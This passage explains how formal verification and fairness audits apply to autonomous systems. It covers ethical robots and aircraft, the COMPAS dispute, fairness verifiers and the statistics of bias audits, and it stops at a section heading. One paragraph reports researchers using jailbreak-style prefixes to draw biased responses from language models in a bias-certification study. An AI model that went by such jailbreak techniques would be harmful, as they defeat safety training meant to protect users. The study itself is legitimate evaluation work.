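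The last row shows why the choice of requirement matters. If every route is blocked, the software picks none, and the requirement still holds because it only restricts routes that the aircraft takes. An examiner who checked only this requirement would therefore approve the software. A second requirement, that the aircraft always eventually takes some route, would fail in this case.

Real models have more states because events unfold over time. Dennis and colleagues ran their model checker on a different emergency, in which an unknown aircraft flies straight at the uncrewed one. The rules of the air require a right turn, but the other aircraft keeps coming. The planner then offers a left turn, a return to base and an emergency landing, each with a list of the duties it might break. The model let the intruder appear or vanish at any moment, so any plan could succeed or fail, and the checker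 covered every order in which the software might try the plans. It confirmed that whenever the chosen plan broke a duty, every plan not yet tried broke one at least as serious. The model had 54 states, and each of the four properties took between 21 and 25 seconds to check.

### What "to the best of its beliefs" concedes

The aircraft's software is a rational agent, meaning a program that decides what to do from explicit beliefs, goals and intentions. A belief is a stored statement about the world, such as "the brakes have failed", and it can be false. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) set out a general framework for agents that choose plans by an ethical policy. They showed that a model checker can prove that such an agent picks the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

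This wording limits what the theorem guarantees. Suppose that, in the brake failure, the planner overlooks the member of staff. Turning right then seems to risk damaging only the aircraft, while turning left seems to risk damaging the lights as well. The aircraft turns right and hits the member of staff, but the theorem is still true because this was the best plan according to the information the agent had stored. The word "available" limits the guarantee further, since the agent can choose only among the plans it has. In the 2013 prototype, the planner was a stand-in that the researchers had written by hand for each scenario.

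"Most ethical" means most ethical according to the policy that someone supplied. The text of the 2013 paper gives the ranks for the brake failure as above, but its printed code reverses them, ranking damage to the aircraft itself as 4 and hitting a crewed aircraft as 1. This is probably a mistake in the listing. But if software used those numbers and still treated higher ones as worse, it would keep the aircraft going straight, and a proof that it always follows its policy would still succeed. An examiner who receives such a proof should check the ranks herself.

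The result is still useful because it concerns the agent's reasons as well as its actions. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) compare a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit stored with one that speeds because it has worked out that this is the only way to avoid a crash. Both cars look the same from the roadside. The first needs a better map or camera. The second raises the question of whether people want cars to break the limit for that reason. An investigator with a proof about the decision software could rule out one explanation for a bad action, which is that the agent ignored a better plan on its list.

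### A robot that predicts who will fall

The aircraft depends on its planner for the list of duties at risk. A robot can instead predict the risks by simulating each action before it acts. Alan Winfield and colleagues built a "consequence engine" that does this for e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. One e-puck had to reach a target while others, standing in for people, rolled towards a hole. The engine gave worse predicted outcomes higher scores, such as 0 if a person was safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into the hole, so the robot would bump into a person to prevent a fall. It saved a single "human" every time, but when two were in danger, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

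Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the engine in a form that a model checker could search. They replaced the laboratory floor with a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. At each step, the robot could move to any square, and each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The checker proved that the robot always reached its target, and that a human did not fall if the robot detected that the human was in danger and had a safe path to them. It could not prove that nobody ever fell, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a human.

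That theorem held for both humans, but when the researchers exported the model to a second tool that calculates probabilities, they found that one human never fell and the other fell 71.9% of the time. The robot's first move always took it to the far corner, the safe square closest to its target. From there, the hole blocked its way to the second human, so the theorem no longer required a rescue. The engine simulated only one action at a time, so it could not predict that a harmless move would leave the robot unable to help later. Dennis and colleagues list this among the limits of their design. An examiner who saw only the theorem would not have known that the robot usually let one of the humans fall.

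They also checked the engine by itself, without a grid. The model checker gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision, or the robot in a collision. In all 65,536 cases, if the engine selected an action that would put a human in the hole, every other action would have done the same. This result does not depend on the crude grid and would carry over to a real building. However, it covers only how the engine ranks its predictions, and the predictions could be wrong.

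### The verified robot from Bristol

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues in Bristol and Liverpool then put a verified decision module on a walking robot. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, they used two NAO humanoids in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. One stood in for a person. The other ran an extra layer of software between the part that proposes tasks and the part that moves the legs. The layer simulated each proposed task. If every task would leave the person too close to a dangerous object, it added three more tasks, each of which would put the robot in the person's path. It then chose a task using Asimov's laws, which again served only as a trial set of ethical rules.

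The robot behaved as intended in the trials. Left to itself, it avoided the dangerous object even though its own goal lay there. When the "person" ordered it to go there, it went. When the person walked towards the danger, the robot first blocked the way, even if it had orders to do something else. Bremner and colleagues report only one representative run of each experiment, so the trials show that the design can work but not how often it fails.

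For the proof, the researchers fed the decision module every possible combination of answers to questions such as "does task 1 leave the person closer to danger than task 2?" With two tasks, the model had 1,192 states, and the checker confirmed that the module obeyed each of the three laws in under a minute. With three tasks, there were so many combinations that the researchers stopped the search after a week.

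Many of those combinations were impossible. For example, task 1 might be safer than task 2, task 2 safer than task 3, and task 3 safer than task 1. The module could not find a best task in such a cycle and chose none, so it quickly failed the check that it always eventually chooses a task. The researchers then added the assumption that cycles never occur. This cut the model to 1,708,076 states, and all the properties held, although checking each law took between 64 and 76 hours on a desktop computer. The researchers acknowledge that such assumptions are not guaranteed to hold. They offer informal arguments for this one, based on how objects behave in space, and suggest that a monitor could check for violations while a robot is running.

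An examiner would find other gaps in the proof. In the rescue trials the robot compared five tasks, but the search behind the proof covered only three. Bremner and colleagues consider three sufficient because the layer adds three when it foresees danger, but the robot already had two. A short mathematical argument could probably extend the result to five, since the module compares tasks in pairs. The proof also leaves out the distance at which the robot treats a person as in danger. The researchers used 1.5 metres in most trials and 1 metre in one, to suit the small arena. The proof would also hold at 10 centimetres, because the checker receives only the results of the comparisons, not the distances.

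### Enforcing the rules while the robot runs

Runtime enforcement works while the robot is in use, so it doesn't need a complete model of what the robot might do. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, which describes the exercise robot with nine SLEEC rules, explains in detail how the enforcement works.

The first component of the enforcement software reads the robot's sensors and the user's smartwatch, and turns the readings into conditions that the rules mention. For instance, a room temperature of 26°C or more becomes "the room is too warm". A second component applies the rules to the current conditions to work out what the robot must do. If a user who values her privacy is about to start training in a room that is too warm, the robot must ask whether it may leave the door open. A third component turns this duty into tasks that the robot carries out before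 whatever it had planned. The robot can switch tasks safely only from a stable state, so if it is carrying a tray, it might have to put the tray down first.

To test the system, the researchers generated 750 random combinations of conditions and worked out in advance what the rules required in each. The software gave the right answer in all 750. It added an average of 76 milliseconds, and at most 104, between a change in conditions and the robot receiving its orders. The time to run the rules grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, so doubling the clauses would about quadruple the time. This hardly matters at realistic sizes, since a set of 39 rules, as large as the biggest one the researchers took from earlier work, ran in about 15 milliseconds.

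The perfect score shows that the software applies the rules correctly to the conditions it receives, but not that a robot could tell whether someone is asleep, distressed or in pain. The tests supplied the conditions directly, on a small wheeled robot that the researchers chose partly so that its own perception would not interfere. They also tried one of the rules on a humanoid robot called ARI, but that prototype does not yet handle time limits. It could not apply the five-minute deadline in one of the nine rules, which has the robot gently wake a sleeping user for a meal and alert a nurse if this takes longer.

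Enforcement also fails if the rules are incomplete. The software treats any behavior as acceptable when no rule applies, which is reasonable only if the rules cover everything that matters. An examiner can conclude from a clean enforcement log only that the robot broke none of the listed rules under the conditions its sensors reported.

### Learned components and misread situations

All these checks rely on decision software made of explicit rules. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, contrasts such software with neural networks and other systems that learn from data, which are much harder to inspect. A speech-recognition network has a huge number of weights, none of which corresponds to a rule such as "treat 'leave me alone' as a refusal". A software agent built on a language model is even harder to inspect, because the same network may interpret the request,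 weigh the options and choose the action.

Researchers can prove some properties of neural networks, such as that a limited change to an input never changes the output. In the workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) write that the methods still scale poorly and can express only a limited range of properties. Engineers also struggle to define some of the properties they want, such as the report's example that a robot should be polite and let people pass when culturally appropriate. An engineer might prove that slight background noise never makes a system classify one recorded "no" as a "yes", but has no formula for what counts as a refusal in every voice and accent.

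The other main limit applies even if every component has readable rules. A proof covers a model, and the world may differ from that model. Luckcuck calls this difference the "reality gap". The Bristol robot, for example, misjudged how long its own walking would take and reached the person from the side instead of in front. The rescue still worked because the layer made a new plan about once a second. The robot also relied on four cameras around the arena to track the position of everything in it, and a home would not have these. It assumed that people walk in straight lines towards objects. If a person wandered or turned back, the robot could predict the wrong danger and apply Asimov's laws correctly to that mistaken prediction.

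Luckcuck's reply is to decide early where to use learning. Engineers can use readable rules for high-level decisions, confine neural networks to tasks such as recognising objects, and design the rest of the system so that a network's mistakes don't spread. The Bristol robot is built this way, and a software agent could be too, if its developer placed a small rule-based program between the language model and the tools it uses. The program could block a payment that nobody had approved, regardless of why the model tried to make it. The program would still need correct information about what each action does.

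Engineers can then check each part by the method that suits it and link the results. Farrell and colleagues describe a planetary rover whose components each have an assumption and a guarantee. One component's guarantee has to satisfy the next one's assumption. In a care robot, engineers might prove that the decision software never calls for help within a minute of a refusal, on the assumption that the speech recogniser reports every refusal. An examiner then knows to test whether the recogniser misses any. If it catches 98 refusals out of 100, the guarantee for the whole robot can be no stronger than that, even though the proof about the decision software is correct.

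Testing can also correct the models behind a proof. In another project that Farrell and colleagues describe, a robot handed table legs to a person assembling a table. It was supposed to let go only when the person's gaze, hand position and grip were right. The team used formal verification, simulation and physical experiments. When one method revealed a problem, they revised the models or requirements used in another. In a project on clearing debris from space, engineers deliberately introduced faults into a robot arm's software, and runtime monitors detected them. Trials on a physical testbed also revealed hardware limitations that had not appeared in simulation.

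Simulation does better than such cases suggest. Luckcuck cites a study by Sotiropoulos and colleagues of 33 bugs that appeared when a robot was used in the field. A crude simulation could reproduce all but one. But the researchers already knew which bugs they were looking for, and discovering an unknown bug in simulation is harder than reproducing a known one.

Farrell and colleagues raise two open questions about applying different methods to one system: whether the methods check the same property, and how much confidence each should contribute to an overall argument. Until someone answers these questions, an examiner has little basis for combining the different methods' results into a single score.

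### Rechecking a developer's proof

An outside examiner who wants to recheck a proof needs the exact property in formal language, the model or source code, and a list of every assumption about the system's surroundings. If the developer checked a model, the examiner also needs the program that produced it from the code, because a faulty translation could leave out behaviour that breaks a rule. She also needs the checking tool with its settings, or the proof itself, and some way to confirm that the product runs that code.

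University researchers often provide most of this. Bremner and colleagues published the code for their robot, decision software and model checker, along with their experimental data. They automated the translation from code to model partly because Dennis and colleagues had rebuilt the consequence engine by hand, and the rebuilt version gave very different probabilities from the experiments with real robots. Even so, Bremner and colleagues' checker examined a model of the decision module, not the Python program that ran on the robot. For full assurance, they recommend a tool that checks Python code directly.

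With model checking, an outsider may have to repeat the whole search, which for each of Bremner and colleagues' three-task results would take about three days on a similar computer. A written proof can be much quicker to check than to find. Suppose a developer wants to prove that a robot never reaches a forbidden state. One standard method is to find an invariant, a condition *I* that satisfies three requirements:

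- *I* is true in every starting state.
- If *I* is true in a state, it is still true after any single step the system can take.
- *I* is false in every forbidden state.

Together these show that the system never reaches a forbidden state, however long it runs. Finding a suitable *I* may take ingenuity and many failed attempts. But once someone has written down *I* and the supporting argument, a checker only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier ones by an accepted rule. The checker does not need to trust the author or know how she found the proof.

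Proofs are a good task for AI systems, even though these systems sometimes state falsehoods confidently. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that a language model's errors do little harm here, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that engineers have verified separately. An examiner can therefore accept a proof even if she distrusts the company that supplied it and the model that wrote it, as long as she runs the checker herself and reads what the theorem states.

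AI has since made proofs far easier to produce. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. The company's model Claude wrote the 13-million-line proof in 11 days, largely without help. A month later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. Such work had previously taken experts years, which made it impractical for most real projects. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, adds that the proofs concern the compiled code, the form a computer runs, so an examiner need not trust the translation from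 source code.

With a sound checker, nobody has to read all 180 million lines of proof, but people do have to read the statements and assumptions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 specified entry points, inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and a modelled processor and operating system. Within those bounds, they address whether a program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A library could still misbehave when a program uses it in some other way.

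These are security properties, not ethical ones. They still matter to an ethics examiner, because an attacker who exploits a memory error might be able to switch off a robot's rules. But "exits without crashing" means the same thing for all 123 libraries, and nobody needs to consult carers or lawyers to define it. A care robot with such a proof could still ignore a clear refusal. Making proofs easier to produce could help more with decision software like the Bristol robot's. The researchers there had no tool to check the Python code itself and gave up one search after a week. An AI system might now prove that the code follows Asimov's laws for any number of tasks, but someone would still have to decide how close to danger a person may go before the robot steps in.

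## Fairness as a formal requirement

Engineers have several formulas for fair decisions, though no agreed formula for politeness in robots. The fairness formulas express different moral ideas, and a system that satisfies one often has to violate another.

### Six ways to write "unbiased"

In this example, a program approves or rejects loan applications. The table compares two groups that differ in a sensitive attribute, which is a personal characteristic, such as race or sex, on which treatment should not wrongly depend.

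| Measure | Requirement | Moral idea | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The program approves the same share of each group | Groups should share a benefit in proportion to their size | Decisions and group membership |
| Selection-rate ratio | One group's approval rate, divided by the other's, stays above a set figure | The same, with room for small differences | Decisions and group membership |
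| Equal error rates | Among people who would repay, the program rejects the same share of each group; among people who would default, it approves the same share | People who would behave alike should run the same risk of a mistake | Decisions, groups and outcomes, including for rejected applicants |
| Equal predictive value | The same share of approved applicants repay in each group | A decision should mean the same thing whoever receives it | Decisions, groups and outcomes for approved applicants |
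| Individual fairness | Similar applicants get the same decision | Like cases deserve like treatment | The program and a measure of similarity |
| Counterfactual fairness | An applicant would get the same decision if her sensitive attribute were different | Nobody should lose out because of her race or sex | The program and an account of what the attribute affects |

In symbols, demographic parity is P(approved | group A) = P(approved | group B), and the difference between the two rates is the demographic parity gap. American employment regulators use the ratio of the rates. Under the four-fifths rule, in federal guidelines from 1978, they generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring procedure harms a group. A procedure with a smaller gap can have a worse ratio. If an employer hires 2% of male applicants and 1% of female applicants, the gap is only one percentage point, but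 the ratio is 0.5, which fails the rule. If another employer hires 90% and 75%, the gap is 15 points, but the ratio is 0.83, which passes.

Neither measure accounts for whether applicants were qualified, although an auditor can restrict the comparison to qualified applicants. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, thinks demographic parity suits hiring and university admissions, where equal proportions may be a legal or institutional goal. She finds it hard to justify for predicting crime.

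Measures that depend on outcomes are harder to check. A lender can find the predictive value of its approvals by waiting to see who repays, but it cannot find its error rates this way because nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

Counterfactual fairness has a simple version and a demanding one. In the simple version, the auditor changes only the sensitive attribute, as in the formula for Germany's driverless cars. In the demanding version, which Kusner and colleagues introduced, the auditor also changes whatever the attribute would have caused. If a loan applicant earns less because she is a woman, her male counterpart should also have a higher income. The auditor then needs a causal model of how sex affects income, and the lender may well dispute that model.

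### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict between these measures became widely known through COMPAS, which scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica studied its scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS labelled Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it labelled Black defendants low-risk about half as often as white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

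Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups, because similar shares of the Black and white defendants with that label went on to reoffend. Flores and colleagues defended COMPAS by a related standard, calibration, which requires each score to correspond to the same likelihood of reoffending in every group.

Both sides had described the data correctly. Chouldechova examined the records of 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants and found that COMPAS had roughly equal predictive values but very unequal error rates. She also showed that no adjustment could have given it both, because four quantities are tied together in any group:

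FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend. PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who reoffend. FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag, and FPR is the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags.

The formula follows from counting people. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but half of the first group and a fifth of the second reoffend.

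| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged and reoffend (80% of reoffenders) | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged but do not reoffend (20% of everyone flagged) | 100 | 40 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/800 = 0.05 |

Among people who will not reoffend, those in the first group are four times as likely to get a false alarm as those in the second. The tool also fails demographic parity, because it flags 50% of one group and 20% of the other. A tool that catches some reoffenders can have both equal predictive values and equal error rates across groups only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool never gives a false alarm.

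In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If predictive values and false negative rates were equal for both groups, these base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The measured gap was larger, mainly because the false negative rate was lower for Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants. They were still 1.72 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, so differences in criminal history did not account for the whole gap.

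Such a gap matters if judges punish people based on their scores. Suppose judges gave a 12-month prison sentence to everyone the tool in the table flagged, and to nobody else. People who would not have reoffended would serve an average of 2.4 months in the first group and 0.6 months in the second.

### Replies to the impossibility result

Nobody disputes the arithmetic, but there are several reasons to doubt that it makes fairness unattainable. One is that exact equality is too strict a requirement. Chouldechova calculated that if COMPAS kept equal predictive values and also equalised false positive rates, it would have to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders. Letting the predictive values differ slightly would allow far more combinations of error rates, and she thinks this may be the best choice in some cases. A court could do this by setting a different cut-off for each race, but two defendants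 with the same score could then get different labels, which many people would call unfair to the individual.

Defenders of calibration and predictive value argue that unequal error rates are the wrong concern. A hypothetical tool might measure everyone's true risk of reoffending, which is either 80% or 20%, and flag everyone at 80%. In a group of 1,000 people with 500 at high risk, its false positive rate would be 20%. In a group of the same size with 100 at high risk, the rate would be under 3%, because nearly all the non-reoffenders there are low-risk. The tool treats everyone with the same risk identically, yet it fails the test of equal error rates.

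This argument is strong if the scores reflect true risk. However, researchers can only observe recorded offences, and many offenders are never caught. According to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the recorded base rates are misleading. A score could then look equally reliable for both groups because it reproduces the pattern of policing.

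A court can also change what happens to people flagged as high risk. American federal probation officers use another risk score, PCRA, to decide who gets help to avoid reoffending. A false positive may then bring someone extra support instead of a longer sentence, so unequal false positive rates do less harm. An auditor therefore needs to know how people use a score before deciding which measure matters.

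### Proving fairness over a model of a population

Software can sometimes prove that a program satisfies a chosen measure of fairness. Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and Drews (2016), in *Fairness as a Program Property*, proposed treating fairness like any other property of a program, such as never dividing by zero. A group measure depends on who applies as well as on the program, so the verifier also needs a population model, a description of how common each kind of applicant is. Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017) presented the first such tool, FairSquare, in *Quantifying Program Bias*.

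In one example, a program hires anyone from a top-five college and anyone else whose years of experience exceed their college's rank minus five. A graduate of the 12th-ranked college therefore needs more than seven years. The program has no information about ethnicity, but in the population model, minority applicants tend to come from colleges ranked five places lower. FairSquare proved that the program hired minority applicants at less than 0.9 times the rate for others, which violated the fairness requirement. It also proved that a revised program, which counts each year of experience five times, met the requirement.

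To do this, FairSquare treats each possible applicant as a point in a space with one dimension for each attribute. The applicants the program would hire fill a region of that space. The hiring rate is the region's volume, weighted by how common each kind of applicant is. FairSquare packs the region with boxes whose volumes are easy to calculate, and their total gives a lower limit on the hiring rate. It does the same for the applicants the program would reject, which gives an upper limit. The search stops when the limits are tight enough to settle whether the ratio meets the requirement.

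Albarghouthi and colleagues tested FairSquare on 13 small programs that predicted whether someone had a high income, each with three population models. A program counted as fair if women got a favourable result at more than 0.85 times the rate for men. FairSquare settled 32 of the 39 cases, finding 21 fair and 11 unfair. It handled a decision tree with 44 conditions, but the largest neural network it could settle had two inputs and two hidden units. With a third input, it ran out of time under all three population models.

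The verdict often depended on the population model. When the model treated attributes such as sex and education as unrelated, every program that FairSquare reached a verdict on passed. When it included correlations between them, three of the four original decision trees failed, although none used sex as an input. A company that supplies its own population model can therefore influence the result, so an auditor should check that model against real applicants.

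A later tool, VeriFair, draws random applicants from the population model until it has enough evidence for a verdict. According to *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018), FairSquare offers the stronger guarantee in theory because it never gives a wrong answer. VeriFair can err, but its users can make the chance of error negligible.

### Searching for two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute

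Individual fairness needs no population model if "similar" means identical except for a sensitive attribute. Let *x* be an applicant's other details, *z* and *z*′ two values of the attribute, and F the network. The requirement is:

for all *x*, *z* and *z*′: F(*x*, *z*) = F(*x*, *z*′)

A verifier uses a solver to search for a case in which two copies of the network, given the same *x* but different protected attributes, make different decisions. If the solver finds one, the auditor has a pair of applicants to show the company. If it proves that no such pair exists, the network is fair in this sense for every possible applicant. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) explains that ordinary robustness tests cannot establish this because they cover only small changes around one chosen input, whereas an unfair pair could be anywhere in the input space. Its method also measures how bad a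 violation is by finding how many clearly different results one applicant could get as her protected attributes change.

The search becomes difficult as networks grow. In a common type of network, each hidden unit is either on or off for a given input, so 30 units can have over a billion on–off patterns. PyFair, the tool in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025), runs the network on actual inputs, records the path each one takes, and uses a solver to find inputs that would take another path. It was good at finding unfair pairs on existing benchmarks, but the number of paths was the main obstacle to proving that none remained. When such a tool finds no unfair pairs, an auditor needs to know whether it finished the search or ran out of time.

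Developers can avoid some of this difficulty by building fairness in from the start. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) starts with a network that the verifier Fairify has proved fair for every input, then trains it with a method designed to keep that guarantee. Other systems prove fairness without revealing the model, but *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work could handle only about 100 parameters. FairProof, one such system, issues a certificate for one person at a time. As *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) notes, it therefore guarantees nothing before the model is in use.

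Even a complete proof of this kind can miss the disparity that FairSquare found. The hiring program in its example never receives an applicant's ethnicity, so changing the ethnicity cannot affect the decision and the program would pass automatically. But it fails the comparison of hiring rates because it relies so heavily on college rank.

### Duties over time

Some researchers have tried to express fairness as a duty that a system must keep fulfilling. *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics* (Priya T.V. and Rao, 2025) combines the two logics introduced earlier and distinguishes stable fairness, which always holds, from transient fairness, which holds only at some times. The distinction is useful for systems that keep learning, since a model can be fair on its training data and unfair once people use it.

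The researchers wrote five properties for COMPAS and five for a loan system, then used a solver called Z3 to check recorded decisions against them. COMPAS failed three, which were meant to require assessment without sensitive attributes, forbid high-risk labels based on those attributes, and forbid high-risk labels for people with no prior offences. The loan data failed two, one requiring the same decision for applicants with similar finances and one forbidding decisions based on sex.

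These results are weaker evidence of bias than they appear, because the formulas do not match their descriptions. The one that is meant to forbid labels based on race is:

for every person *i*: ¬P(η(*i*) → σ(*i*))

P means "it is permitted that", and σ means that COMPAS labels the person a likely reoffender. η is described as meaning that the system considers the person's sensitive attributes, but in the data it is true of everyone recorded as African-American, whether or not race affected their score. The arrow is also a problem, because an "if–then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Forbidding η → σ therefore requires every defendant to be Black and not labeled a likely reoffender, so a single white defendant would break the rule even if the tool were fair.

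Other properties have similar faults. In the COMPAS data, "performs recidivism assessment" is true of people who reoffended, so the duty to assess people without using race becomes a requirement that every defendant who is not Black has reoffended. The loan system passed a requirement to let rejected applicants appeal only because the encoding counts every rejected applicant as having an appeal.

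The requirement about similar finances is closer to a standard definition of fairness because it compares pairs of people. The loan data violated it, but two men with similar finances and different results would be enough to violate it too, and that would show inconsistency rather than sex discrimination.

Priya T.V. and Rao say they checked recorded decisions, not the models' internal workings, and that their results illustrate a method rather than establish findings about deployed systems. They give no measurements of how the method scales. An auditor who receives a similar report should translate each formula back into plain words, using the definitions in the data, before relying on a "satisfied" or "not satisfied" result.

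### Certifying language models

Exact verifiers cannot yet handle large language models. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) note that such verifiers need access to a model's weights and become too imprecise as models grow. Their tool, LLMCert-B, needs only black-box access, so model size is no obstacle. It estimates the probability that a model responds without bias to a set of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention.

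To use LLMCert-B, an auditor first chooses a distribution of prompts and a program that detects bias in the responses. LLMCert-B then draws sets of prompts at random, counts how many get unbiased responses, and calculates a range that very probably contains the true rate. For example, if all 50 sampled sets passed, the 95% range would run from about 0.93 to 1. Chaudhary and colleagues added prefixes to ordinary prompts, using either random text or variations on known jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training). Several of these prefixes easily produced biased responses from leading models, and larger models were not consistently fairer.

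A certificate of this kind depends on the prompts, the bias detector and a judgement about when a person's demographic group should make no difference to the answer. Chaudhary and colleagues exclude questions such as how to prepare for becoming a parent, where a good answer might vary with the person's sex. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) addresses this problem with about 2,500 pairs of prompts. An automated process labels each pair by whether demographic information should affect the answer, following a policy written with domain experts. An auditor could use such labels to avoid penalising a model for giving a pregnant patient different medical advice.

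Other recent methods try to limit bias while a model is running. *COFT* (2026) compares each prompt with a copy that hides the sensitive attribute, and reduces the resulting differences in how the model chooses each next word. Its guarantee applies to individual words or parts of words, and the paper warns users not to treat it as total immunity from bias. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) concerns models that score work or assess people, for instance for loans. It aims to make any sufficiently large bias indistinguishable from noise, so nobody has to list every possible bias in advance.

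### What a fairness certificate can state

An auditor can certify that a specific measure of fairness stays within a stated bound for a stated population, but not that a system has "no bias". When base rates differ between groups, a useful but imperfect predictor that passes one measure will fail another, and even a proof that a system passes one measure holds only for the population or inputs it covers. For a lender, the auditor might write that version 3 of its program approved women at no less than 0.9 times the rate for men, among adults who applied in Ohio in September 2026. If she worked from a sample, she would add how confident she was. Someone who cares more about wrongful rejections could then see that the certificate does not cover them.

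The version and date matter because a model can change without its user's knowledge. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked language models from five providers whether to fund a startup and how much money to give it, varying only the founders' gender, origin and university. Every model favoured founders from elite universities in every round of testing. Only one of the models from the first audit was still available under the same name a year later, and its preference had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. An investor who relied on the first audit would therefore have overestimated that model's bias.

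## Finding bias in a system one does not own

After choosing a measure of fairness, an auditor has to find out whether the system meets it. The company may hold millions of past decisions, but an outside auditor may have only the product's public interface and test cases she writes herself. These can be enough to find a difference in how the system treats two groups. In experiments by Goyal and colleagues, data and computing power mattered more for this task than access to the model's internals.

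### Planning the search

The auditor first lists the people the system affects, including those who never chose to use it, such as pedestrians near a driverless car. She then works out where the system could treat people differently. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) covers three faults in training data: too few examples of a group, labels that contain prejudice, and harmless-looking features that stand in for a sensitive attribute. The paper proposes a "data bias profile" to document such faults, and notes that researchers have done little to establish which of them matter most or how they interact. Bias can also enter at points other than the training data.

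| Where bias enters | How it could happen in a care robot |
|---|---|
| Training data | The speech recogniser learned from few people with slurred speech |
| Labels | Annotators marked refusals in a strong accent as "unclear" |
| Sensors | The camera loses sight of darker-skinned users in dim rooms |
| Objective | Developers rewarded the number of tasks finished, so the robot favours users who are quick to serve |
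| Deployment | A care home uses it with residents whose language nobody tested |
| Rules | A meal-time rule assumes that no user fasts |

Next, the examiner chooses a measure, gathers cases, estimates the gap and its margin of error, and checks whether chance could explain it. If a real gap remains, she looks for its cause.

### How many cases are enough

The most direct evidence is a sample of real decisions. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), for example, compared language models with a hiring model in commercial use, on real résumés. The sample has to be large enough for the question. If an auditor has *n* cases from each of two groups, with approval rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the 95% margin of error on the gap is:

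1.96 × √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* )

The margin is widest when both rates are 50%. A margin of 0.05 then requires *n* = 1.96² × 0.5 / 0.05², or about 770 cases per group. If both rates were 10%, about 280 per group would be enough.

An auditor needs more cases to reliably detect a five-point gap than to estimate a gap to within five points. With 770 cases per group, the margin of error is about five points. A true five-point gap would then look statistically significant only about half the time, because the estimate is as likely to fall below five points as above it. The auditor needs about 1,570 cases per group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

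| Aim, in the worst case | Cases per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Gap within 5 points, two groups | 770 | 1,540 |
| Gap within 2.5 points, two groups | 3,070 | 6,140 |
| 80% chance of noticing a 5-point gap, two groups | 1,570 | 3,140 |
| Gaps within 5 points, 24 groups | 770 | 18,480 |
| The same, corrected for 23 comparisons | 1,880 | 45,120 |

Two sexes, four ethnic groups and three age bands make 24 groups. The totals apply only if the auditor can collect equal numbers from each. If one group makes up 1% of applicants and she samples at random, she needs about 77,000 applications to find 770 of its members.

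The last row adjusts for repeated tests. An auditor who compares 23 groups with a reference group, each at the usual 5% level, should expect about one false alarm even if the system is fair. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each gap needs stronger evidence. Repeating one test over time also makes a false alarm more likely. Vadlamani and colleagues want auditors to monitor systems continuously because data and users change, but an auditor who tested a fair system on fresh data every month at the 5% level would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

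### Pairs that differ in one characteristic

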